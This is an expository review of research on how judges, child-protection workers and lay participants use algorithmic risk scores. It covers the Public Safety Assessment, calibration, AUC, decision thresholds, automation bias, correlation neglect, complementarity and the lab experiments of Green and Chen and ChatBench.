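# How people use algorithmic risk scores and rankings when they make decisions

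## What a risk score tells the person who decides

An algorithmic risk score is a number that estimates how likely a bad outcome is, such as a missed court date or an injury to a child. An algorithm computes it from recorded facts about a person or a case. Courts, child-protection agencies, hospitals, police forces and employers give their staff these scores but let them make the decisions. Researchers study what the staff do with the scores and whether their decisions improve.

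Much of this research comes from American bail courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) note in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* that about two thirds of the counties in one survey of pretrial practice used a risk assessment tool for this decision. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient tool to start with because its developers have published every step of the arithmetic.

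### From the record to the decision

In this invented example, police have arrested a 22-year-old man for theft. A charge from an earlier arrest is still pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court hearing last year. He has never served a sentence and has no record of violence. A court employee looks up these facts, and software converts them into points using the tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool. The last row of the table below gives the share of people with each score who had the outcome in the developers' data, as reported in a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

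| Recorded fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Score | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 (no flag) |
| Rate in the developers' data | 31% | 48% | 2.5% |

The researchers Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp derived the points from a statistical model. They used about 750,000 past cases to estimate how strongly each fact was associated with each outcome, then rounded the results to make scoring easier. All of those cases involved defendants whom a court had released at some point, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also arises whenever someone tries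 to check a judge's decisions against outcomes.

People made choices at every stage of this arithmetic. The developers chose to predict arrests because no court has a record of all crimes, but an arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what the defendant does. The developers also chose the cutoffs. If police had arrested the same man a day after his twenty-third birthday, he would not have received the two points for age. His total would have been 5 instead of 7, and his new-arrest score would have been 4, which has a rate of 30 per cent instead of 48.

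Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to report the three PSA results separately, but each jurisdiction writes its own rule for turning them into a recommendation, or suggested action. The grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* combines the score for missed court dates with the score for new arrests to give one of five risk levels. These levels are risk bands, categories made by dividing a range of scores. Our defendant falls in Level 4, and he would stay there at 23 even though his score changes so much at that age. A violence flag would have raised him to Level 5.

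Another city could draw the grid differently without changing the model, because the grid reflects how much risk local officials will tolerate and what supervision they can pay for. The range of recommendations is also a policy choice. *Promoting Success*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, says the grid should set levels of release and never include detention. It also asks courts to express scores as a likelihood of success, so the man's 48 per cent chance of a new arrest would become a 52 per cent chance of no new arrest.

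The judge receives a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation, and usually has other material too. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge has a police officer's sworn account of the incident, the defence lawyer may mention a job or family in the area, and the prosecutor may add details of the arrest. The PSA uses none of this. It is the judge's private information, meaning information about the case that the person deciding has but the model was not given.

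A high risk score describes what is likely to happen if the court does not intervene, but it does not show what an intervention would change. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism of risk scores in *Triage Score*. They divide defendants into four groups: those who would avoid a new arrest with or without cash bail, those whom bail would keep from a new arrest, those for whom bail would lead to one, and those who would be arrested again either way. Two defendants with the same score can belong to different groups. Bail prevents new arrests only in the second group, and the score does not show who belongs to it.

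### How much information the score carries

A tool is well calibrated if its stated risks match the actual frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 cases given a 20 per cent risk have the outcome. Suppose that in our defendant's county only 30 of every 100 released people with a score of 5 are arrested again. The published 48 per cent then overstates the risk by more than half, and a judge who trusts it will be too harsh. Local checks can reveal this error, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, found that very few validation studies report calibration.

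A risk score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing among defendants. If three out of ten defendants will be arrested again, a tool that gives all ten a 30 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish those who are more likely to be arrested from those who are less likely.

The usual measure of how well a tool separates cases is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose two of seven released defendants are arrested again. Their scores were 5 and 3, and the other five defendants' scores were 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. Matching each rearrested defendant with each of the others gives ten pairs. The 5 is higher than four of the other five scores and the 3 is higher than three, so the rearrested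 defendant has the higher score in seven of the ten pairs, and the AUC is 0.7. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

Real tools do about as well as this toy one. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. Desmarais and colleagues describe predictive validity in these studies as typically good to excellent by the standards of their field, but the score still puts the wrong person higher in roughly 27 to 36 of every 100 pairs. The score is informative, but not enough for a judge to be confident about any one defendant, so private information could still matter a lot.

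Scores for rare outcomes need more careful reading. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) report in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that typically under 1 to 3 per cent of released people are newly arrested for violence. A tool that predicted "no violence" for everybody would therefore be right at least 97 times in 100, so simple accuracy is a poor measure here. Because violent arrests are so rare, most people given the PSA's violence flag are not arrested for violence either. The flag appears at violence scores of 4 and above, and in the developers' data between 4.3 and 11.1 per cent of people with those scores had a violent arrest, depending on the score. Roughly nine in ten of even the highest-scoring group had none. A judge who takes a "yes" beside the flag to mean that violence is likely has badly misread it.

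### Three questions that need separate answers

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise their review around three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it. The distinction is useful because advocates and critics of risk scores often answer one of these questions with evidence about another. The AUC figures above concern only prediction.

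Comparisons between statistical formulas and human judgment go back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he found that simple formulas predicted at least as well as clinicians in nearly every study he could find. Grove and Meehl extended the comparison in 1996 to 136 studies from education, psychology and criminal justice. On average the formulas predicted better than people, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023).

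An average over 136 studies does not settle the matter for a particular tool in a particular court. A judge has information that the model lacks, but can also be distracted by a defendant's manner or by fatigue, and either effect could be larger. In the Wisconsin bail trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that following the PSA recommendation mechanically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. Their comparison tests both the scores and the county's rule for turning them into advice.

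Suppose, though, that a tool is more accurate than the judge. Out of 100 cases, the judge alone would get 35 wrong and the tool 30, with both wrong in 15. A judge who used the tool would make only those 15 errors by always choosing correctly when the two disagreed, but 50 by always choosing incorrectly. Researchers call it complementarity when the judge and tool together do better than either alone, which here means fewer than 30 errors. Neither the AUC nor a comparison of the judge's accuracy with the tool's shows where between 15 and 50 errors a court will fall.

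Supporters of the tools partly concede this. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that scores should be compared with unaided judgement, which often takes a few minutes per case, and that scores improve on it. But they limit their claim that scores can help reduce detention to cases "when their results are actually used to inform decision-making". Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which promotes the PSA, acknowledges that the lack of rigorous studies of implementation leaves many questions open about whether assessments lead to better or worse decisions in practice.

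Decisions also depend on more than predicted risk. A sentencing judge may agree that a defendant is low risk and still impose prison because the crime was serious. Counting that sentence as a failure to use the score mistakes a difference in aims for an error in prediction.

### What counts as relying too much or too little

Over-reliance means following the tool when the person's own information should have led to a different decision. Under-reliance means departing from the tool when following it would have been better. Both terms describe results without specifying their causes. Two tendencies that could produce these results are automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because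 the tool did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative.

Concern about automation bias came out of research on cockpits and control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves operators to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and deprives them of the practice they need to handle those failures. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996, and Skitka later tested for the bias in a flight simulator. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse".

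In a laboratory, researchers can measure these tendencies fairly directly. To measure commission errors, they plant wrong advice and compare the share of people who follow it with the error rate of a group that has no aid. To measure omission errors, they set the aid to give no alert when something has gone wrong. To test for algorithm aversion, they show some participants an algorithm making mistakes, then let all participants choose between its forecasts and a human's.

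When people estimate a number, the standard measure of how much they use advice is weight on advice. It is the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the gap between the two. Suppose a judge first puts our defendant's risk at 30 per cent, then sees a score equivalent to 60 per cent and settles on 45 per cent. The judge moved 15 of the 30 points towards the score, so the weight is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it.

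Whether a weight of 0.5 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the two estimates were, which the weight does not measure. A group average of 0.5 may mean that everyone split the difference, or that half ignored the advice and half copied it. The measure also requires a recorded first estimate, and judges at bail hearings do not write one down.

Studies of real decisions therefore tend to measure agreement, the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, or the rate of overrides, the share in which it does not. Neither measures reliance by itself, because people and tools often reach the same conclusion independently. In the Wisconsin trial, decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it. In the randomly chosen cases where the judge did not see it, decisions still matched 69.9 per cent of the time, on the figures that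 Ben-Michael and colleagues give. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5 per cent figure alone would overstate how much the judge relied on it.

Those 5.6 points are evidence of influence, but the changes could be good corrections, bad ones or a mixture. To call any of them over-reliance, a researcher has to know what the judge knew and compare outcomes over many cases. If one man with a 48 per cent risk is released and stays out of trouble, that doesn't prove anyone wrong. In Dane County, the researchers had no record of the additional information that lawyers gave at the hearing. Utah judges make the first bail decision from paper files alone, and the researchers for *Triage Score* obtained the documents those judges saw.

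## Theory: how a score should be used, and models of why people depart from it

We need a standard for how much a judge should rely on a score before we can say that the judge relied on it too much. Researchers usually take this standard from decision theory, which treats a decision as a choice between two possible mistakes. The standard is demanding, and nobody expects staff to do the arithmetic. But people can fall short of it in several ways, each of which should produce a different pattern of decisions.

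### When a risk is high enough to act on

A child-protection worker has taken a call about a family and must either send an investigator or close the case. She can make a needless visit (a false positive, with cost c_FP) or miss a child who comes to harm (a false negative, with cost c_FN). If the probability of harm is p, a visit has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and closing the case has an expected cost of p × c_FN. A visit is the better choice when

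p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is four times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.20. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.50.

Data cannot settle how bad each kind of error is, because that is a value judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make this point about courts, where someone has to decide whether violent crimes deserve a lower cutoff than other crimes. Two workers can therefore agree about a family's risk and still disagree about whether to visit, without either of them misusing the score.

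Suppose the family's score is 20 per cent, which is at the threshold. The worker also has a teacher's account that the boy flinches when his father collects him. In past cases, accounts like this were three times as common for children who later came to harm as for children who did not, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 3. To combine the account with the score, the worker converts the score to odds (20 to 80, or 0.25), multiplies by 3 to get 0.75, and converts the result back to a probability (0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43 per cent). This is above the threshold, so she should send the investigator. If the teacher's account were instead reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of one third, the risk would fall to about 8 per cent and she should close the case.

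Multiplying by 3 is correct only if the score doesn't already reflect the teacher's account. If the teacher had already filed a report and the score included it, the risk is still 20 per cent, and a worker who multiplies by 3 counts the same fact twice. Most real cases fall in between. The teacher's worry may partly come from knowing the family's history, which is also in the model's data, so the right multiplier is above 1 but below 3. The worker can't estimate the right multiplier unless she knows what went into the score.

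### Equal risk and unequal benefit

The threshold formula makes the generous assumption that a visit always prevents the harm. We can drop this assumption by assigning a loss of 1 to every visit, whichever family receives it, and a loss of 5 to every injury. Missing a preventable injury is then 4 units worse than making the visit, so the threshold for a fully effective visit is still 0.20. A visit that only lowers the risk of injury is worth making if it lowers that risk by more than 20 percentage points.

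Suppose two families both have a 30 per cent risk. In one, the danger comes from a mother's exhaustion, and the agency can arrange childcare that would cut the risk to 5 per cent. In the other, it comes from a relative whom the agency cannot trace, and a visit would cut the risk only to 27 per cent. The first visit prevents 1.25 units of expected harm and the second prevents 0.15, and each costs 1. An accurate risk score is the same for both families, but a worker is right to override it for the second.

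*Triage Score* uses the same distinction to sort defendants into four groups. A model trained on past outcomes does not estimate what a visit changes, because that requires comparing similar families who did and did not get one. An experienced worker may have some sense of what a visit changes, or may wrongly believe she does. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a field trial in which children's outcomes improved when workers could consult a score, although the workers did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest, as one possible explanation that fits their results, that the workers were judging the benefit of a visit as well as the level of risk.

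### Averaging and anchoring

The simplest model of how people use a score is that a person's final estimate is a weighted average of her own first estimate and the score, with the same weight on the score in every case. It predicts that the final estimate will always lie between the two.

Averaging the two estimates can be badly wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 per cent of the patients who have it and 1 per cent of those who do not. A flag from either one implies a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both flag the patient and they used separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent. A doctor who averages the two estimates of 6.5 per cent stays at 6.5 per cent and sends the patient home. Averaging is right only if both flags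 came from the same evidence.

A fixed weight also oversimplifies behaviour. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) discusses a two-stage model from Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which a person first decides whether the algorithm is enough better than she is to be worth considering, and only then decides how far to follow it. This model predicts a cluster of people who do not change their judgement at all and others who change it a lot.

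Anchoring is a different explanation, in which a person sees the score before forming a view, starts from it, and adjusts too little. If so, people who record their own estimate first should end up further from the score. Fogliato and colleagues tried both orders with online participants who predicted re-arrest, and found no clear difference in accuracy, according to Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. That is weak evidence against anchoring, since being pulled towards a fairly good score need not make anyone less accurate.

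### Counting the same evidence twice

The worker who multiplied by 3 when the score already reflected the teacher's report treated two overlapping sources as independent, an error economists call correlation neglect. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Amine Bennouna, who studies this error in AI-assisted decisions, compares it to an echo chamber, because the machine repeats what the person already thinks and the person becomes more confident without learning anything.

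Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn the idea into a model of yes-or-no decisions. They treat evidence as a pool of cues, some held by the worker, some by the AI system and some by both. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. The worker's awareness runs from 0, where she ignores the overlap, to 1, where she allows for it correctly. Her trust multiplies the weight she gives the AI's evidence, and a value of 1 means no discount. A worker with awareness and trust both at 1 never does worse with the AI than without it.

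For a worker with no awareness, a weak AI lowers accuracy whenever overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2. If her trust is 1, that means any overlap above one half. At an overlap of 0.9, the formulas give three ranges:

- If the AI's evidence is less than 0.80 times as informative as her own, she does better alone.
- From 0.80 to about 1.07 times, she and the AI together do better than either alone.
- Above that, the AI does better without her.

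Halving her trust lowers the point at which the AI starts to help from 0.80 to 0.60, so distrust partly protects someone who double counts. But it also means that a strong AI alone becomes more accurate than the pair slightly sooner. Replacing a very weak AI with a somewhat better one can make her less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to count twice.

The damage is small in this version of the model, however. If a worker is right 76 per cent of the time alone, her accuracy under the formula never falls below about 75 per cent with trust of 1 and an overlap of 0.9. Double counting mostly makes her surer of the answer she already favoured, which seldom changes the answer when the cutoff is at even odds. It matters more at other cutoffs. A family whose true risk is 15 per cent belongs below a threshold of 20 per cent, but a worker who counts a likelihood ratio of 3 a second time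 will put the risk at 35 per cent and send an investigator.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two chatbots. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2 per cent alone to 82.4 per cent with a chatbot. The workers gave the AI's evidence about 28.5 per cent of the weight it deserved. The data ruled out that they ignored the overlap completely, but did not show exactly how aware of it they were.

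This experiment is a poor test of the warning about double counting, because at a trust of 0.285, overlap would have to exceed 0.86 before even a weak AI did harm. Kong and colleagues estimated overlaps of only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The experiment does show that workers relied too little on the stronger chatbot. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4 per cent, while the workers using it scored 85.1. They followed GPT-4o in 70 per cent of disagreements. When the researchers simulated a rule that followed it in 92 per cent, accuracy rose by 2.6 points.

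The same kind of rule made results 1.4 points worse with Llama. The rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the chatbot's accuracy on each question, while workers could also read the chatbot's answer and judge its reasoning. Staff who see only a risk score have no reasoning to judge. Kong and colleagues warn that estimates from online workers may not carry over to medicine or hiring.

### Recommendations that are costly to reject

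In the models so far, the person wants only to get the decision right. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add a personal penalty for going against the tool and being wrong. A judge might fear an audit or a public backlash. He might also treat the recommendation as the default and feel a loss from departing from it more strongly than an equal gain, as in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory.

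If needlessly detaining someone counts as a loss of 1 and releasing someone who goes on to offend counts as a loss of 4, a judge who cares only about these mistakes detains above a risk of 0.20. Suppose he also expects a personal loss of 5 if he releases a defendant against the tool's recommendation and the defendant offends. His threshold then falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 0.10, for defendants the tool recommends detaining. If he puts such a defendant's risk at 0.15 after hearing the case in court, he detains the man even though he believes release is the better decision for everyone but himself.

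McLaughlin and Spiess prove that higher personal penalties increase agreement with the tool but never improve decisions, and usually make them worse, because the judge stops acting on some of his private information. The effect is largest in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure of the outcome does not fear an error and decides as he would have anyway. They also prove that giving a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving none, which cannot happen when people use the information correctly and face no such penalties.

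One of the paper's examples suggests that this need not be common. The judge observes one number between 0 and 1, the tool uses another, and the defendant offends if the two add up to 1 or more. With losses of 1 and 4 for the two kinds of mistake, the judge's expected loss is 0.40 per case without a recommendation and 0.20 with one. Adding the personal penalty of 5 raises the loss to about 0.206. Even a judge so afraid of blame that he never released anyone against a recommendation to detain would have a loss of 0.225, far below 0.40. The example favours the tool because the two numbers are independent and equally informative. If the tool added little to what the judge already knew, there would be much less benefit to offset the distortion.

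Suppose a judge can already see the score and knows the rule that turns it into a recommendation. The information-based models predict that changing the rule, but not the scores, would not affect his decisions, because the recommendation gives him no new information. This model predicts that his decisions would change, because he dislikes going against recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess also ask when a tool should withhold its recommendation altogether.

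Blame can also affect decisions when there is no recommendation. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a man who then commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out if he detains a man who would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who therefore treats a missed crime as nine times as bad as needless detention, instead of four times, has a threshold of 0.10 in every case. He will often override recommendations to release and seldom override recommendations to detain. Under recommendation-dependent preferences, by contrast, the threshold shifts to favour whatever the tool recommends, so a judge who dislikes going against it overrides fewer recommendations of both kinds. The two motives are hard to separate because a recommendation can change who gets the blame, and a judge may feel safer releasing someone when he can point to a printout that recommended it.

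### Less effort with a better tool

A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions, because it gives people less reason to do the work of collecting private information. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. A worker who reads every file catches half of the errors, so 10 remain. The agency then buys a better tool that is wrong in only 12 cases. Reading all 100 files would now catch only 6 errors, and the worker decides that this no longer justifies the effort. She stops reading, so 12 errors remain, 2 more than with the old tool.

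Economists study such trade-offs as rational inattention. The worker judges the tool correctly, so better information about its accuracy would not help and might even make her read less. This is one possible cause of automation bias, and it predicts that staff will miss a larger share of a tool's errors as errors become rarer and workloads grow.

But a tool can also free up effort for something more useful. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score in their trial saved teams from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what the new allegation meant given that history. Whether effort falls or moves elsewhere probably depends on whether the tool replaces the part of the work that produces private information, and on whether anyone gives the staff more cases to fill the time they save.

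### Aims the score leaves out

A judge may want to deter others or punish a serious offence, and a child-protection worker may care about treating families fairly or about what the law will allow the agency to do next. These concerns change the weight given to each kind of error in the threshold formula. The resulting departures from the score should depend on facts relevant to the concern involved, such as the seriousness of the charge, and should continue however accurate the tool becomes.

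People can disagree with a score because of what it predicts. The score in Grimon and Mills's trial estimated the chance that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. Its developers chose placement because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in the agency's records. A worker trying to prevent injuries has good reason to depart from a score that predicts placements.

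But it would be a mistake to excuse every departure by assuming the person had another aim. A judge who was swayed by a defendant's manner can describe that reaction as a principle. The evidence of a real aim is more convincing if the same judge departs in the same direction whenever the relevant fact is present.

### When a person and a tool can do better together

Amin and colleagues show that, for common ways of measuring prediction error, the benefit of an AI system's help is the value of the information it adds to what the person already has, minus a penalty for using that information badly. That value depends on the AI's accuracy and on how much its information overlaps with the person's. An AI system that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be excellent and still add almost nothing. A better model does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If it improves by drawing more cues at random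 from the same pool, the share of its cues that the person already has stays about the same.

Complementarity also requires that the person know something the tool does not, and use it in the right cases. Donahue and colleagues show this with scenarios that each have two equally common types of case. In each scenario, the person's average loss, or error, is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50.

| Scenario | Type of case | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on the person | Together |
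|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the wrong source | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.79** |
| Weight on the right source | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.53** |
| Same weights, larger differences | 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| | 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
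| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.45** |

Relying more on the wrong source makes the combination worse than either the person or the algorithm alone. In the second scenario the person relies more on the right source, but the combination still does not beat the algorithm, because she is only slightly better than it on type 2 cases and does not rely on herself completely there. The combination beats the algorithm only when the person and the algorithm have very different strengths. The average weight on the person is 0.5 in all three scenarios, so it cannot be used to tell which scenario a court or hospital is in.

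Donahue and colleagues find that when a combined system achieves complementarity in this model, at least one group does worse than when the person decides alone. In the third scenario, the loss for type 2 cases rises from 0.35 to 0.46 because the person gives some weight to an algorithm that is worse than she is on those cases. If type 2 cases came mostly from one ethnic group, that group would bear most of this added loss even though decisions improved overall.

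Donahue and colleagues assume that within each type of case the combined loss lies between the person's and the algorithm's. That assumption fails in the rare-disease example, where the doctor combined two weak pieces of evidence about the same patient into strong evidence. Complementarity can therefore come from combining evidence within a case, which the model leaves out, as well as from choosing the right source for each type of case.

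Before designing for either, an agency would want to know whether its staff have any information to add. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tests whether experts add anything that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. An agency could take families whose records are the same in the data the model uses, so that they must get the same score, and check whether workers' judgements still separate those who came to harm from those who did not. If they do, the workers have information that isn't in those data. Comparing the workers' accuracy with the tool's doesn't settle the question, because people who do worse overall may still know something useful.

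Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, build a method on this test. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) explains that cases can be grouped together if no model in a chosen class can usefully tell them apart, even when their records are not identical. The method uses the expert's judgement only within such groups. Alur and colleagues prove that it improves on any predictor in the class where the expert has something to add. In their data, algorithms often beat people on average, but people could still improve predictions for particular cases that the researchers could identify in advance. However, an algorithm determines when the human judgement counts, whereas in a courtroom the judge does.

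### Why a calibrated score can still be hard to use

A worker who has useful information and wants to use it selectively may still not be able to work out how. In an invented example of 200 families, half score 5 per cent and half score 15 per cent, and the worker has noted which ones worry her.

| Score | Worker's view | Families | Children who come to harm | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Worried | 10 | 4 | 40% |
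| 5% | Not worried | 90 | 1 | 1% |
| 15% | Worried | 90 | 14 | 16% |
| 15% | Not worried | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, with 5 of the first 100 children and 15 of the second 100 coming to harm. The worker's worry is informative too, because harm is more common among the families that worry her at both scores. With a threshold of 0.20, the right policy is to visit only the worrying families with the lower score. This could happen if the higher scores came from a long history with the agency, which also worries the worker, while her worry about a low-scoring family came from something the caller said. Few people would find this policy for themselves, because it is natural to assume that a higher score is always a stronger reason to act.

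Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that calibration alone does not rule out this kind of situation. They propose a property called alignment, which roughly means that when the person is equally confident about two cases, the one with the higher score also has the higher risk. A policy in which trust rises steadily with the score can then be the best one. Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. For the families in the table, that would mean four scores instead of two. The developers would need a record of what the worker thought before she saw the score, which few agencies keep.

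### Telling too much reliance from the wrong reliance

Many experiments define appropriate reliance as following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that this definition leads to contradictions. If people with a tool do better than people alone but worse than the tool alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in individual cases, most of the errors often come from accepting wrong advice, which the same definition counts as relying on the tool too much.

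Guo and colleagues' alternative uses only cases in which the person's initial judgement differs from the tool's recommendation. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the final decision follows the tool. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks the better of the two options in each case. Reliance loss is how much worse this ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the tool exactly as often as the real person did. Discrimination loss is the rest of the real person's shortfall, which comes from following the tool in the wrong cases.

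The 100 cases from the previous section show the difference. The judge got 35 wrong when deciding without the tool, the tool got 30 wrong, and 15 of those cases were the same. The two disagree in 35 cases, and the tool is right in 20 of those. For simplicity, assume the files contain enough information for an ideal judge to tell which answer is right whenever the two disagree. She then gets only the 15 shared cases wrong, 15 fewer than if she always followed the tool.

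Judge A follows the tool in 20 of the 35 disagreements, as often as the ideal judge, but the tool is right in only 13 of them. She wrongly follows it 7 times and wrongly rejects it 7 times, which brings her total to 29 errors. Her reliance loss is zero, and her discrimination loss is 14 of the 15 errors that an ideal judge would have avoided. Judge B follows the tool too often, in 30 disagreements, but he is right all five times he rejects it. All of his loss is reliance loss, and he makes 25 errors, four fewer than Judge A.

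Telling Judge B to question the tool more often could help, but the same advice would probably make the decisions of Judge A worse, who needs to know which recommendations to question. The measure is limited in that it requires a recorded first judgement, as weight on advice does, and treats the decision as a choice between two answers, so it does not cover someone who combines evidence to reach a third. The ideal judge's performance is also hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation that fits past cases too closely will overstate how well anyone could do.

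Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three published experiments. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered law-school entrance questions with an AI's help and followed it more often than was ideal. This lowered their performance very little, and most of their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In a study by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly from also using the participants' judgments. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing complementarity.

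The third was the re-arrest study by Fogliato and colleagues, whose participants gave a probability and a yes-or-no prediction for each defendant. They did better at the probabilities than at the yes-or-no predictions. No fixed rule connected the two answers, so the participants were not applying a single threshold, whether 0.20 or any other value.

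## Laboratory experiments with lay participants

Many experiments on risk scores use members of the public, usually recruited through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people do short tasks for pay. Participants read brief case descriptions, called vignettes, and predict what happened next. Some also see a risk score. The researchers use past cases with known outcomes so they can check every prediction.

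In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) applied this design to bail. Their cases came from records of American felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. They trained a model on five facts about each defendant, such as age and previous arrests, to predict who would miss court or be arrested again. Its AUC was 0.67, close to that of tools in use. Each of 554 participants estimated the risk for 25 defendants, in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers randomly chose 304 of them to see the model's score, leaving 250 to judge without it.

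For each estimate, participants earned 8 cents multiplied by 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Under this rule, a version of the Brier score, participants can expect to earn the most by reporting the risk they believe is correct. A participant who believes the risk is 30 per cent can expect to earn 79 per cent of the 8 cents by saying so, 75 per cent by saying 50 per cent and 70 per cent by saying zero.

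Participants are randomly assigned to see the score or not, and both groups judge the same defendants, so the difference between their average estimates measures the score's effect. Court records seldom allow such a clean comparison because courts that adopt a tool often change other things at the same time. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) used the other common design, in which each participant makes a prediction, sees the advice and predicts again. This design shows which participants changed their predictions, but people may be more reluctant to change an answer they have just committed to.

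### How far people move towards the advice

In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who saw the risk score earned an average reward of 0.786, compared with 0.756 for those who did not. Relying on the score alone would have earned 0.807. With a cutoff at 50 per cent, the false positive rate was 17.7 per cent without the score, 14.8 per cent with it and 10.1 per cent for the score alone. Fewer than a quarter of the participants who saw the score did better than the score on the 25 defendants they assessed.

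In the full dataset, 29.8 per cent of released defendants broke the terms of their release. If the rate was similar among the defendants in the experiment, a participant who answered 30 per cent for every defendant would have earned a reward of about 0.79. That is as much as the average participant earned with the score, and more than the average participant earned without it. The score itself did only slightly better than this constant guess, so the task gave participants little opportunity to show skill.

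The score still had a large influence on the estimates. On average, the estimates of the group that saw it were 61 per cent of the way from the other group's estimates to the score, which is comparable to a weight on advice of 0.61. Among the 156 participants who explained their method, about half said they started from the score and adjusted it, and over a third said they formed their own view first. Both groups earned about 0.79. The ten who said they copied the score earned 0.81.

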